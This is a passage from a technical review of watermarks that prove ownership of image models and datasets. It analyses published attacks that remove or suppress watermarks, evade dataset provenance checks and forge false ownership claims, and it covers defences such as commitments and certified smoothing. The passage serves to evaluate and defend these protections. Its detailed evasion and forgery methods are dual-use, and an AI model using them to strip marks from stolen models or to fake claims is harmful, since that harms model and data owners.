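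The general rule may also be what makes these watermarks vulnerable to stand-ins. A network that has learned that a certain kind of noise means "bird" can unlearn that rule from imitations. Adi's abstract images each have their own random label, so there is no rule to unlearn, and the stand-ins lowered the watermark accuracy only from 60% to 54%. Lee and colleagues recommend a single target label for robustness, but their own results on adaptive attacks make that advice look doubtful. An owner who follows it also gives up the clean statistical test that random labels allow.

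### How broken is broken?

Adi's abstract images rank as the weakest scheme in the last column of the table, where all nine attacks succeeded on MNIST, but this ranking depends heavily on the 80% threshold. After the six fine-tuning, extraction and pruning attacks on the MNIST model, watermark accuracy was still between 39% and 78%. If there were 100 abstract images, as in Adi's design, that is well above the 21 matches an owner needs to pass the binomial test. The owner would also pass after adaptive extraction on CIFAR-10, which left 27% accuracy, because an unrelated model has about a one in 800,000 chance of matching 27 or more labels.

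Shafieinejad and colleagues had earlier used extraction to reduce the same kind of watermark to about 9% on MNIST. The results probably differ because their attacker had plenty of unlabelled digits, while Lee's had only half the test set and made up the rest with pictures of clothing. The marked model may well reveal some of what it learned about abstract images when given inputs so unlike digits.

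The adaptive attacks sometimes did worse than the ordinary ones. On German traffic signs, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the stamped-pattern watermark to 0.4%, but adaptive fine-tuning left it at 54%. Lee and colleagues found that their autoencoders were good at imitating noise masks but bad at imitating stamped content. The adaptive attack also left the traffic-sign model's unrelated-picture watermark at 99.8%. When they stopped using the extra pictures from other datasets, that watermark fell to 0% with no loss of accuracy.

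Lee and colleagues count this as a success because an attacker is free to include or drop the extra pictures. But a real thief has no triggers to test with and would not know which version had worked. They could check that the model no longer responds to their own stand-ins, but that is reassuring only if the stand-ins are good substitutes for the real triggers. The published results are therefore closer to what a lucky or very careful attacker could achieve than to what a single attempt would usually achieve.

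Many attacks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet failed because the model lost too much accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes. The attacker also had only about 50 test images per class for CIFAR-100 and 25 for TinyImageNet, compared with 500 for CIFAR-10. These failures are weak evidence that the watermarks are stronger on larger tasks, since an attacker with more images might preserve the model's accuracy.

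### Adaptive tests by the designers

Ten of the eleven schemes had originally been tested against at most three of the six existing attacks, and none against an adaptive one. Some newer papers do include attackers who know the scheme, and two from 2026 report strong resistance for very different kinds of model.

*ArmSSL* protects encoders, networks that learn from unlabelled pictures to turn any picture into a list of numbers, its features. Other people then build classifiers on top. The encoder's owner can't know which classes a thief's classifier will have, so assigning a wrong label is not an option. Instead, the owner picks a group of similar pictures, adds a trigger to a copy of each, and trains the encoder to give the two versions unrelated features. Writing $x_i$ for a clean picture, $x_i'$ for its triggered copy, $e$ for the encoder and $S$ for the number of pairs, this part of the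 training minimises

$$
L_{\text{wm}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left|\cos\big(e(x_i),e(x_i')\big)\right| .
$$

A cosine of 1 means the two sets of features point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. To check a suspect classifier, the owner queries it with both versions of each picture, runs the same kind of paired t-test as Li and colleagues, and claims the model if the p-value is at most 0.05.

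The training also spreads the features of triggered images among those of ordinary images. In two earlier encoder schemes, the triggered images' features formed a tight cluster, and a backdoor detector distinguished watermarked encoders from unmarked ones with 99% accuracy. With the features spread out, its accuracy was 55%, close to chance.

*ArmSSL* includes three knowledgeable attackers. One knows the trigger pattern and plants a new backdoor with it, hoping to overwrite the old one. This strengthened the owner's evidence in seven of eight tests and lowered accuracy by up to 14 points. Another knows the embedding procedure and the pictures the owner used, but not the trigger. This attacker puts their own trigger on the pictures and trains the encoder to give both versions similar features. Accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 7.3 points, and the largest p-value afterwards was $1.7\times10^{-10}$,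 so the owner could still identify every model easily. This attack is the closest of the three to Lee's stand-in attack, but Lee's attackers optimised their stand-ins against the stolen model, while this one just chose a trigger.

The strongest attacker knows everything, including the trigger, and trains the encoder to increase the cosine that $L_{\text{wm}}$ reduces. At moderate strength, this attack removed the watermark from classifiers for traffic signs and house numbers but lowered their accuracy by 20%. On the other tasks the watermark remained detectable, but with p-values very close to 0.05. *ArmSSL* treats this as a success for the watermark, because a thief who ruins the model gains nothing, and considers an attacker with this much knowledge extremely improbable.

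The second point is fair for the trigger and the chosen pictures, which the owner keeps secret. The first is less convincing. A p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence in an accusation of theft, and the watermark would already have failed on those tasks at the 0.001 level that Poursiami and colleagues used. The attack as written also has no term to preserve accuracy. The owner's training includes one, which keeps the features of ordinary pictures close to those of the original encoder. An attacker who knows the whole procedure could add the same term, using the stolen encoder as the reference. The 20% loss may therefore be due more to the crudeness of the attack than to the strength of the watermark.

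*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardVLA, a watermark for models that control robots. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. A normal trigger watermark could make the arm do something dangerous, so GuardVLA doesn't alter the movements. The owner hides a fixed message in the training images. To check a suspect model, the owner replaces two of its internal modules with specially trained ones, which output a confidence that the watermark is present. The suspect model's provider has to allow this replacement, so the owner can't run the test as an ordinary customer.

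Sun and colleagues tried to suppress the watermark in one model on one group of simulated tasks.

| Attack | Tasks completed | Watermark confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 100% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 86.4% | 100% |
| Distillation | 93.2% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning against the owner's test | 86.6% | 100% |

They conclude that the watermark is hard to remove without hurting the model, but the attack set-ups are weaker than their names suggest. Rounding does not target this scheme. In the distillation test, the student started as an exact copy of the watermarked model and trained for only 400 steps, whereas the students that lost their watermarks in Yang and colleagues' experiments started from fresh weights.

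In the last attack, the attacker has the advantage of training directly against the owner's secret detection modules. But the term for removing the watermark had a weight of only 0.01, compared with 1 for doing the task, and training lasted at most 1,500 steps, compared with 150,000 for planting the watermark. The confidence stayed at 100%, so the attack barely affected its target. Sun and colleagues report only this weighting. Results for a range of larger weights would show whether the watermark is robust or the attack was too weak.

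They also give a mathematical argument that the watermark survives moderate fine-tuning. Let $G$ be the largest gradient during fine-tuning and $R$ the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The weights can then move a distance of at most $GR$. Suppose that the detector's score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of movement, and that marked models score at least $\Delta$ higher than unmarked ones on average. The watermark then remains detectable if

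$$
K\,G\,R<\frac{\Delta}{2}.
$$

The argument is sound under its assumptions, but Sun and colleagues give no values for $K$ or $\Delta$, so an owner can't use it to tell how much fine-tuning is safe. They also limit the claim to fine-tuning that isn't designed to defeat the test, so it doesn't cover adaptive attackers.

Tests like these can show that a scheme is breakable but not that it is robust, because a failed attack shows only that this attack failed at these settings. Designers have little reason to keep improving an attack after it fails, whereas thieves have a strong one. Lee and colleagues found that at least five of their eleven schemes fell to stronger versions of attacks that the designers had already tried. The hidden-logo scheme's designers, for instance, had reported that it withstood query filtering, but Lee's filter recognised its triggers at least 85% of the time on four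 of five datasets.

A designer's tests can therefore show that a scheme is weak, but not that it is strong. They are most believable when they go against the designer's interest, as with the borderline p-values in *ArmSSL*. Outside testers also make debatable choices, such as the 80% threshold, which made Adi's scheme look much worse than it would in an actual dispute. It would help if designers and outside testers both published watermark and test accuracy over a range of attack strengths, so that readers could apply their own threshold.

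### Attacks on dataset watermarks

Someone who steals a marked dataset has more freedom than someone who steals a finished model. They can clean the pictures before training, choose how to train, and change how the finished model answers queries. *DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods for detecting the use of a dataset under these conditions. Five of the methods plant a recognisable behaviour, as a dataset watermark does, and four look for signs that the model has learned the dataset's particular examples. The tests included 17 attacks that try to hide the use of a dataset and 5 that try to make a model trained without the dataset appear to have used it. The attackers didn't need to know the exact detection method, because each attack targets a property that many methods share.

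None of the nine methods was reliable. The most damaging result for planted marks came from a simple preprocessing step, running the stolen pictures through a denoising autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, this defeated four of the five planted marks and lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points. For the scheme of Li and colleagues, the share of stamped pictures that received the target label fell from 100% to 16%. This finding is more credible because Li also helped create DATABench and is therefore reporting the failure of their own method.

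Another headline result conflicts with the study's own definition of a successful attack. Shao and colleagues write that a wavelet filter, an older way to remove noise, evaded seven of the nine methods. They also say that an attack fails if it lowers accuracy by more than 10%, and the filter lowered it by between 10.5 and 15.5 points in every case.

They repeated some tests with a more modern kind of network on 100 classes of ImageNet and concluded that the vulnerability remains, but the detailed results are more mixed. Two of the five planted marks were undetectable in this setting before any attack, which is a serious problem but a different one from vulnerability to attack. The other three survived the noise-removing autoencoder that had been very effective on CIFAR-10, but were defeated by reprogramming, in which the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and applies a learned transformation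 to its inputs. Reprogramming lowered accuracy by between 4.9 and 6.3 points. A thief could therefore still evade every planted mark on ImageNet, but would lose more accuracy than on small images.

An accuser can frame an innocent model by slightly altering pictures until the model gives the answers that the test looks for. One attack with access to the model's weights raised the apparent success rate of Li's mark from 10% to 98%. The best attack using queries alone reached only 35%, but the p-value was still practically zero. A method called ZeroMark was much harder to fool because its test examines how the model behaves near the border between two classes, not only which labels it gives. A commitment like the one in Adi's design would rule out such forgeries if it had to predate the suspect model.

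Shao and colleagues left out generative models, such as text and image generators. They argue that methods for detecting training data in these models are not yet stable even without an attacker, so there is no reliable baseline for testing their robustness. A protected dataset may be a tiny fraction of the billions of training examples, and the outputs vary from run to run.

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, go further and describe one attack meant to work against every kind of dataset mark. They write the thief's aim as

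$$
\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,V(f_\theta),
$$

where the first term is the error of the model $f_\theta$ on the task, $V$ is the result of the owner's test, and $\alpha$ sets how much the thief cares about evading it. The thief can't compute $V$, because it depends on the owner's secret. Zhu and colleagues therefore rely on something that all useful marks have in common, which is that ordinary data almost never sets them off.

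The thief first trains a teacher model on the stolen dataset, which learns both the task and the mark, and then distils it into a student using only pictures from outside that dataset. To choose these pictures, Zhu and colleagues use a model trained on captioned pictures to sort a large public collection into the task's classes, and keep only the pictures that the teacher puts in the same class. If a picture set off the mark, the two models would probably classify it differently, and the thief would discard it. The teacher's detailed scores can carry traces of the mark even when its top answer is normal, so a further step makes the student less sensitive to small changes in a picture.

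In their experiments, the attack removed the marks of all eleven methods tested and outperformed nine earlier attacks on both evasion and accuracy. This seems to conflict with the poor results Lukas and colleagues got when they extracted models with unrelated pictures. Careful selection of the pictures probably explains the difference. ImageNet is large enough to contain plenty of cats and trucks, so the pictures that remain after sorting are related to the task even though they come from a different source.

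This attack, which trains a student model only on ordinary pictures, will be hard for designers to get around. They make sure that ordinary pictures don't set off the mark, because otherwise authorised users would get wrong answers and the test would flag innocent models. The student therefore has almost no chance to learn the mark.

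## Overwriting, rival ownership claims and exposed triggers

A thief who can't remove the owner's watermark can try to claim the model instead. One way is overwriting, which means planting a second watermark in the model. This may erase the first watermark, so that only the thief passes the ownership test, or leave both in place, so that both parties pass. The thief can also leave the model unchanged, search for inputs it already gets wrong in a way that supports the claim, and present them as a trigger set. A defence against one of these attacks often does nothing against the others.

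### Planting a second watermark

Adi and colleagues took models trained from scratch with 100 trigger images, planted 100 new ones, and then fine-tuned the models. Accuracy on the original triggers rose, while accuracy on the new ones dropped sharply. This is probably because a watermark planted after normal training is weaker than one present from the start, which puts the thief at a disadvantage. However, Chen and colleagues later found this kind of gentle fine-tuning too weak to remove much, so the result doesn't cover a thief who fine-tunes hard first and then plants a new watermark.

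Later results for trigger watermarks are mixed. In *ArmSSL*, overwriting mostly strengthened the owner's evidence. But Lee and colleagues found in tests on handwritten digits that nine attacks, including planting a second watermark, all succeeded against Adi's scheme.

Erasure is easier to demonstrate for watermarks stored in the weights, where a second watermark can change the same values that encode the first. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2026) retrained watermarked CIFAR-100 models on CIFAR-10 while planting an attacker's watermark. They varied the learning rate and the strength of the new watermark (its weight in the training loss). The table shows the share of the owner's bits that could still be read correctly, where guessing gives about 50%. The attacker's watermark was fully readable every time.

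| Strength and learning rate | Uchida's scheme | GreedyMark | VoteMark | NeuralMark (new) | Accuracy of the NeuralMark model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.001 | 100% | 48.8% | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| 1000 and 0.001 | 53.9% | 49.6% | 59.4% | 100% | 93.1% |
| 1 and 0.005 | 73.0% | 50.0% | 78.9% | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| 1 and 0.01 | 62.1% | 49.6% | 60.2% | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| 1 and 0.1 | 47.3% | 53.1% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 75.2% |

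The attacker could erase the three older watermarks with almost no loss of accuracy. Yao and colleagues' scheme, NeuralMark, failed only when the model had become much worse.

NeuralMark protects the owner's bits by hiding which weights carry them. The owner runs a secret key through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of fixed length, here 256 bits. The owner then repeats this string along a layer's weights, keeps the weights that line up with a 1, and filters the remaining weights the same way. For example, if the owner's string is 1010, the attacker's is 0110 and the layer has 16 weights, each party keeps eight weights after one round, and they share four. After two rounds, each keeps four and they share none. The standard version uses four rounds, so an attacker's watermark mostly changes weights that the owner doesn't use.

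The hash also blocks forgery. With Uchida's scheme and VoteMark, an attacker could invent a message and, without changing the weights, compute a key that extracts it from the model with 100% accuracy. In NeuralMark the message must be the hash of the key, so every adjustment to the key changes the message unpredictably. Each forgery attempt has less than a one in $2^{128}$ chance of reaching the 88.29% pass mark. Yao and colleagues tested only ten random forgeries, so the assurance comes from the hash function, not the experiment. As with any weight-based mark, the owner still needs access to the suspect model's weights.

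### Two trigger sets that both pass

Suppose an owner releases a ten-class image classifier with 100 triggers, and a thief copies it and plants 100 more. An examiner runs both sets through the disputed model. The model's outputs match 98 of the owner's labels and all 100 of the thief's. Neither score could plausibly come from guessing, so both trigger sets are connected to the model. The thief's higher score is not evidence of ownership, because a newly planted watermark has had less time to fade, so the examiner needs to know which set was planted first.

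The owner can prepare for this with a cryptographic commitment:

1. Before releasing the model, the owner puts the triggers, their labels, the model and the owner's name into one record, and adds a long random number.
2. The owner computes the record's hash and publishes only that short string, in a place that reliably records the date.
3. In a dispute, the owner gives the examiner the full record. The examiner hashes it again and checks that the result equals the published string.
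4. The examiner runs the triggers from the record through the suspect model.

Nobody can work out the triggers from the published string, and the random number stops anyone from confirming a guess. The owner also can't later find a different record that produces the same string. These two properties are called hiding and binding. Adi and colleagues commit to each image and each label separately, so 100 triggers need 200 commitments.

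A commitment doesn't prove when it was made, so Adi and colleagues suggest posting it on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain. If the owner's commitment is dated March and the model comes out in April, a thief who first saw the model in April can't have an earlier commitment. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the earlier timestamp settles such disputes. The exception is when an insider takes the model before the owner commits.

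They also knew of no existing model with such a timestamp. Yao and colleagues offer another way to settle disputes without one. If the thief's watermark was added on top of the owner's, the owner can produce an earlier copy that carries only the owner's watermark, while the thief has only copies that carry both. Overwriting therefore helps the thief little unless it also erases the first watermark.

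This argument holds only if watermarks are hard to remove. A thief could claim that the model was originally theirs, and that the supposed owner stole it, added a watermark and then removed the thief's to make the "earlier" copy. An examiner can't dismiss that story if ordinary fine-tuning removes the thief's kind of watermark. The thief could also extract a surrogate model that lacks the owner's watermark and add their own, so that the copy carries only the thief's watermark.

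An earlier copy is also little help if the thief hasn't planted a watermark and instead presents inputs that already fool the stolen model as triggers. Those inputs will probably fool the owner's copy too, because the two models are nearly identical, so the owner's copy would seem to carry both watermarks. Without a dated commitment, the examiner would have to rely on other evidence, such as training records or dated correspondence.

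### Triggers that nobody planted

A timestamp can show when a claimant chose the triggers, but not how. Liu and colleagues used this limitation to claim ownership of models that hadn't been trained yet. Their false accuser trains a model on data similar to what the future victim will use, along with several others for the same task. The accuser then alters ordinary pictures slightly until all these models mislabel them, and commits to the pictures and wrong labels as if they were a planted trigger set. Such adversarial examples often fool other models trained for the same task, so the victim's model is likely to give the same wrong labels when it is released.

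The table shows the results for Adi's scheme with 100 triggers. The suspect models differed from the accuser's in design and, except perhaps for Amazon's, in training data. The usual pass mark is the average score of unrelated models and real copies, and the strict one is the lowest score among real copies.

| Falsely accused model | Usual pass mark | Strict pass mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 29% | 48% | 94.3% |
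| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 23.5% | 32% | 72.6% |
| Amazon's Rekognition face service | 42.4% | 59% | 68.4% |

Liu and colleagues found that false ownership claims succeeded against all six schemes they tested at the usual threshold. Making the triggers took less than 20 minutes once the accuser's models were trained. They write that only one scheme resisted at the strict threshold, but their results show that *DAWN* also resisted on CIFAR-10, where the false claim scored 69.3%, below the required 76%.

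Assigning labels with a secret key doesn't solve the problem. *DAWN* does this, but it deliberately gives slightly altered versions of a picture the same label, so the accuser can compute the label first and then make small changes to the picture until the model outputs that label.

An examiner can defend against these claims by training a few unrelated models and running the triggers on them. If those models also match, the triggers don't identify anybody's model. An accuser with access to the examiner's models could design triggers that don't match them, so the examiner should keep the models private. Letting the examiner choose the triggers is safer, but every owner would have to contact the examiner before releasing a model, even though few would end up in a dispute.

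The accused can also train their model to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the usual pass mark for Adi's scheme. It also reduced the model's accuracy by 3.2 points. The false accuser needs data similar to the victim's, so models trained on rare or private data may be safer.

False ownership claims are easier to make without timestamps. An accuser can query the finished model and make triggers that fool only that model, so the examiner would not detect the false claim by testing the triggers on unrelated models.

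Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation as a Watermark*, attribute this ambiguity to how little information a trigger watermark carries. They call it "zero-bit" because the test checks only for misclassification, and every model misclassifies some inputs. They propose keeping each trigger's correct label and hiding a message in how the model reaches its answer.

To read the message, the owner divides a trigger picture into $k$ parts, blanks out random selections of them, and records how confident the model remains in the correct label. Each row of a matrix $M$ lists which parts stayed visible in one query, and $v$ holds the corresponding probabilities. The owner then estimates the importance of each part:

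$$
w=(M^{\top}M+\lambda I)^{-1}M^{\top}v ,
$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. The sign of each entry in $w$ gives one bit. To plant the message, the owner adds a term to the training loss that pushes these signs towards the chosen bits.

On CIFAR-10 and 100 classes of ImageNet, Shao and colleagues recovered at least 98.9% of messages of 64 to 1,024 bits. Most models lost less than one point of accuracy, but the longest message lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 points on ImageNet. In tests on independent models, the lowest p-value was 0.012, which is just above their limit of 0.01 but isn't surprising among 36 tests.

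A long message makes an accidental match very unlikely, but the owner still has to fix it in advance. Otherwise a thief could take any picture, read off its signs and claim the resulting string as their watermark. A message that spells out a logo would be harder to fake, but for text generators Shao and colleagues used random strings, which look the same as strings read off afterwards. A dated commitment to ordinary triggers already stops a thief from passing off mistakes collected after a model's release as triggers, so the "zero-bit" objection is strongest against claims without a date or tests that accept any wrong answer.

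### Overlapping dataset watermarks

Several watermarks can also end up in the same model without any theft or fraud. A dataset may pass through several distributors who each mark it, or a company may combine marked data from several publishers. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 25 dataset watermarks in *DWBench* and tested many of them in both situations. They measured the share of marked samples that a test detects when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked ones, so a score near 5% means the test can't tell the two apart.

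When distributors mark a dataset one after another, the order can matter a great deal. In image classification, Li and colleagues' scheme scored 88% to 92% when followed by any of eight other watermarks, but only 5.9% when followed by a ninth, Sleeper Agent. When applied after Sleeper Agent, it scored 90.7%. In nearly a third of the results, however, a watermark scored lower when applied second than when applied first.

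False alarms are more worrying, because they can lead an honest publisher to accuse someone falsely. Ren and colleagues marked data for several users with the same method but different triggers, then tested the trigger of someone whose data they had not used. One method, UBWP, makes the model give marked pictures varied wrong labels instead of one target label. The outsider's trigger scored 6.9% with one user's marked data and 84.7% with five users' data, almost the same as the 87.5% average for the real users. The model had probably learned to give wrong answers to this general kind of trigger. Shao and colleagues describe this weakness, which arises because the test accepts any misclassification.

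Image generators had similar problems. With five users, the outsider scored 54.7% under a watermark called EnTruth, compared with 59.6% for the real users. Another watermark's score rose to 100% whenever EnTruth was also present, regardless of which was added first. This suggests that the other watermark's test was partly detecting EnTruth's mark.

Dated commitments can't prevent these errors, because the outsider may have chosen the trigger honestly and long before the model existed. A useful check would be to repeat the test with several decoy triggers that the publisher made by the same method but never used. If the decoys score as well as the real trigger, the test doesn't show whose data the company used.

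### Testing without showing the triggers

To run an ordinary test, the owner has to send the triggers to the suspect's server. Liu and colleagues point out that the suspect need not know a test is taking place, but a careful suspect could save the queries and study them later. They could then block similar inputs or fine-tune the model to give the triggers their normal labels, so every later test might fail even if the first succeeded.

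How much a single trigger reveals depends on the scheme. If every trigger carries the same noise mask, one query may be enough to expose the mask. Adi's abstract images are unrelated to each other, so someone who sees some of them learns nothing about the rest. An owner with 100 of these images could run five tests with 20 different images each. In a ten-class task, 8 matches out of 20 would still be enough to rule out guessing at the 0.1% level.

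Adi and colleagues also sketch a zero-knowledge protocol, in which the owner proves that the committed triggers work without revealing them. The owner can repeat the proof any number of times, but both the owner and the verifier need the model itself. The protocol hides the triggers from the verifier, but it can't hide them from a suspect who answers queries on their own server.

Disclosure can also compromise privacy. If a hospital uses real scans with false labels as triggers, it sends patients' images to the party it suspects of theft. The same concern applies to methods that use training records as evidence, such as the one in *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which tests image generators with a private set of the owner's training data. A commitment keeps such records secret only until the owner has to open it.

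*ZeroMark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests for dataset watermarks without ever sending the model a marked picture. It relies on the border between classes, where a tiny change to a picture changes the model's answer. In a model trained on marked data, adding the secret pattern pushes pictures towards one target label, so the direction of change that most quickly takes a picture across the border into that label should resemble the pattern.

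The owner starts with a clean picture and changes it step by step until it lies on the nearest part of the border, at a point $x^{*}$. The owner then adds small amounts of random noise $u_i$ and records how the answers change. This gives an estimate of the direction:

$$
g\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x^{*}+\delta u_i)\,u_i .
$$

$N$ is the number of noisy queries, $\delta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\phi$ is positive if the model gives the label being tested and negative otherwise. A service that returns only labels reveals just the sign of $\phi$, which is enough for an estimate.

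On their own computer, the owner measures the cosine similarity between $g$ and the secret pattern and subtracts the average similarity to several random patterns. They repeat this with about 500 pictures, for the target label and for others. A t-test on the highest scores shows whether the target label stands out. The owner must use the highest scores because the signal is weak. In one experiment, 74% of the target label's scores overlapped with those of other labels. If each picture independently has a 26% chance of giving a clear score, 16 pictures give a 99% chance of at least one.

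Guo and colleagues prove that the direction lines up with the pattern for a simple stamped trigger, assuming a smooth model and an unlimited number of marked training examples. With a realistic number of examples, the match is much weaker. For a stamped patch on CIFAR-10, the average of the highest similarities was 0.102 for the target label and 0.028 for the others, which was still enough for reliable detection. Across four watermarks and two datasets, p-values were $10^{-12}$ or lower for models trained on the marked data and 0.74 or higher for models trained on unmarked data or on data with a different watermark.

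The new test's queries also looked much less like marked pictures than the ordinary test's did. For the stamped patch on CIFAR-10, a measure of shared information was 64.3 for the ordinary test, 18.1 for the new test and 15.9 for clean pictures.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy is unproven. Their measures compare individual queries with marked pictures, but the suspect sees all the queries and answers and can calculate the same directions as the owner. Averaging hundreds of these directions might reveal the pattern even if no single query does.

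A test on CIFAR-10 takes about half an hour, which is acceptable for a rare dispute. The method also needs one fixed target label, which is a bigger restriction because it rules out random labels like Adi's.

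## Designs that resist removal and the new weaknesses they create

Extraction and fine-tuning remove simple watermarks because a network can do its ordinary task without keeping its trained responses to the triggers. Between 2020 and 2024, several groups designed watermarks that were harder for a thief to remove. Some tied the triggers to ordinary data, some trained the watermark to withstand changes in the weights, and some widened the range of images around each trigger that the model labels the same way. These watermarks survive more attacks, but most reduce accuracy more than Adi's does, and some make the model much easier to fool.

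### Tying triggers to ordinary data

A small experiment by Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, shows how separate classifying ordinary inputs and recognizing the watermark can be. They trained a digit classifier with 32 hidden units, using a white square as the trigger. Digits with the square activated different units from ordinary digits, and fewer of them. A thief who queries the model with only ordinary digits therefore learns almost nothing about the units that respond to the trigger.

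Sharing units between the two tasks doesn't solve the problem by itself. In another example, a tiny network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if their sum exceeds 1. As a watermark, it also returns 1 whenever the second number is −1, and one unit handles both tasks. A surrogate trained on the network's outputs for ordinary pairs still returned 0 when the second number was −1, because those outputs contained no information about how the unit behaves outside the normal range.

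Jia and colleagues' scheme, Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), gives all triggers one target label and trains the network to represent them much as it represents ordinary pictures of that class. It measures the mixing with the soft nearest neighbour loss:

$$
\text{SNNL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;g_j=g_i}e^{-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|z_i-z_k\|^2/\tau}} .
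$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's internal representation of picture $i$, $g_i$ records whether the picture is a trigger or an ordinary one, and $\tau$ sets how quickly distant pictures stop counting. The fraction is roughly the share of a picture's near neighbours that belong to its own group. If the triggers form a separate cluster, the share is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, the share is about a half and the loss is about 0.69. The owner wants mixing, so training subtracts this loss, summed over the layers $l$, from the usual one:

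$$
L=L_{\text{task}}-\kappa\sum_{l}\text{SNNL}_l .
$$

A larger $\kappa$ gives a more robust watermark and a less accurate model.

In the test, the thief had the original training pictures without their labels and knew the network's design. Over six combinations of dataset and network, the surrogates matched between 19% and 66% of the triggers, after subtracting the matches of an unmarked model, compared with 0.3% to 9% for surrogates of ordinarily marked models. EWE lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average and 3.3 at most. The weakest result was on CIFAR-10, where the marked model matched only 26% of the triggers and its surrogate 19%. Jia and colleagues calculate that the owner would need just under 100 queries to identify that surrogate with 95% confidence, a standard at which one innocent model in twenty would be wrongly identified as a copy.

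EWE also depends on the type of network. In a ResNet, each block adds its input to its output, which makes it hard to hide the difference between, say, a "1" with a square and a "9". Forcing the two together can make the model confuse real 1s and 9s, so Jia and colleagues took the triggers for their ResNets from a different dataset. Ngo and colleagues left EWE out of their tests on vision transformers because its changes to the layers were written for ResNets.

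Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEA-Defender*, instead made the triggers themselves out of ordinary material. The owner combines pictures from two classes, such as an aeroplane and a car, in a secret way and gives the result a third label. A thief who wants a working model has to query it with aeroplanes and cars, so the queries contain the same visual features as the triggers. Training minimises three terms:

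$$
L=\alpha_1L_{\text{task}}+\alpha_2L_{\text{wm}}+\alpha_3L_{\text{eva}} .
$$

The watermark term $L_{\text{wm}}$ trains the model to give the mixtures their assigned label while keeping their features close to those of the two source classes. The evasion term $L_{\text{eva}}$ trains it to give images mixed in any other way one of their true labels, so that only the secret mixture triggers the watermark. An algorithm sets the three loss weights during training.

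On average, surrogates matched 83% of the triggers, above the 30% that Lv and colleagues require for an accusation. Surrogates still matched 64% when the thief used a different architecture from the owner's. In a direct comparison with different architectures, surrogates matched only 3.4% of EWE's triggers, so EWE seems to work only when the thief copies the owner's architecture.

### A guarantee against small changes

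Experiments can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) therefore proved that removing their watermark requires changing the model's weights by at least a certain amount. This amount is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

The owner makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and takes the median of their watermark accuracies. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a thief changes the weights $\theta$ by some $\delta$ smaller than $\varepsilon$, then

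$$
h_{50\%}(\theta+\delta)\;\ge\;h_{p}(\theta),\qquad p=\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma),
$$

where $h_p$ is the $p$-th percentile of the noisy copies' scores and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, $p$ is about 16%. If 84% of the noisy copies now match at least 51% of the triggers, no change smaller than 1 can push the median below 51%. To make the noisy copies score well, the owner also adds noise to the weights while training on the triggers.

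For text stamped on CIFAR-10 images, Bansal and colleagues could guarantee a watermark accuracy of 100% if the weights moved by a distance of up to 0.6, but 51% at 1 and only 5% at 1.2. Fine-tuning moves the weights much further. The first pass through the data moved them by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by almost 20 at 0.001. Chen and colleagues found even the higher rate too low to remove Adi's watermark, so the guarantee covers only changes much smaller than those a serious attack would make.

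Bansal and colleagues defend the small certified distance by pointing out that a change of 1.8, chosen to do the most damage, reduces the model's accuracy to 8.4%. Certifying a watermark in a model that no longer works would be useless. However, the guarantee has to cover changes in every direction, and a thief can make large changes in some directions without harming the model's performance on its ordinary task.

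The smoothed test also needs the suspect's weights. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001, it still gave 100% on CIFAR-10, but ordinary queries would have shown the owner only 10.9%, slightly less than the 14.1% for a watermark planted without noise. The watermark had apparently survived in the weights but no longer showed in the model's answers, much like the suppressed watermarks that Ngo and colleagues brought back. Smoothing helped more when the thief started from the stolen weights and trained on the model's own labels. In that case, 81% of the triggers still worked, compared with 30% without smoothing. Adding a high learning rate and a penalty on large weights reduced the smoothed test's result to zero. The noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 points.

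### Widening the margin

In *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) explained that triggers are lost in extraction because of their position relative to the decision boundary, which divides the possible pictures into regions by class. An ordinary picture with a false label sits in a small pocket inside the region of its true class. A surrogate learns the boundary from other pictures, so it doesn't reproduce the pocket. In their demonstration, the original model gave all its triggers their assigned labels, and the surrogate gave none of them those labels.

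Their remedy was to enlarge the enclaves. During training, the owner looks for the small change $\delta$ to each trigger $x$ that most threatens its false label $y'$, and then trains the model to keep the label despite that change:

$$
\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y')\in T}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y'\big).
$$

This is the usual training against adversarial examples, applied only to the triggers.

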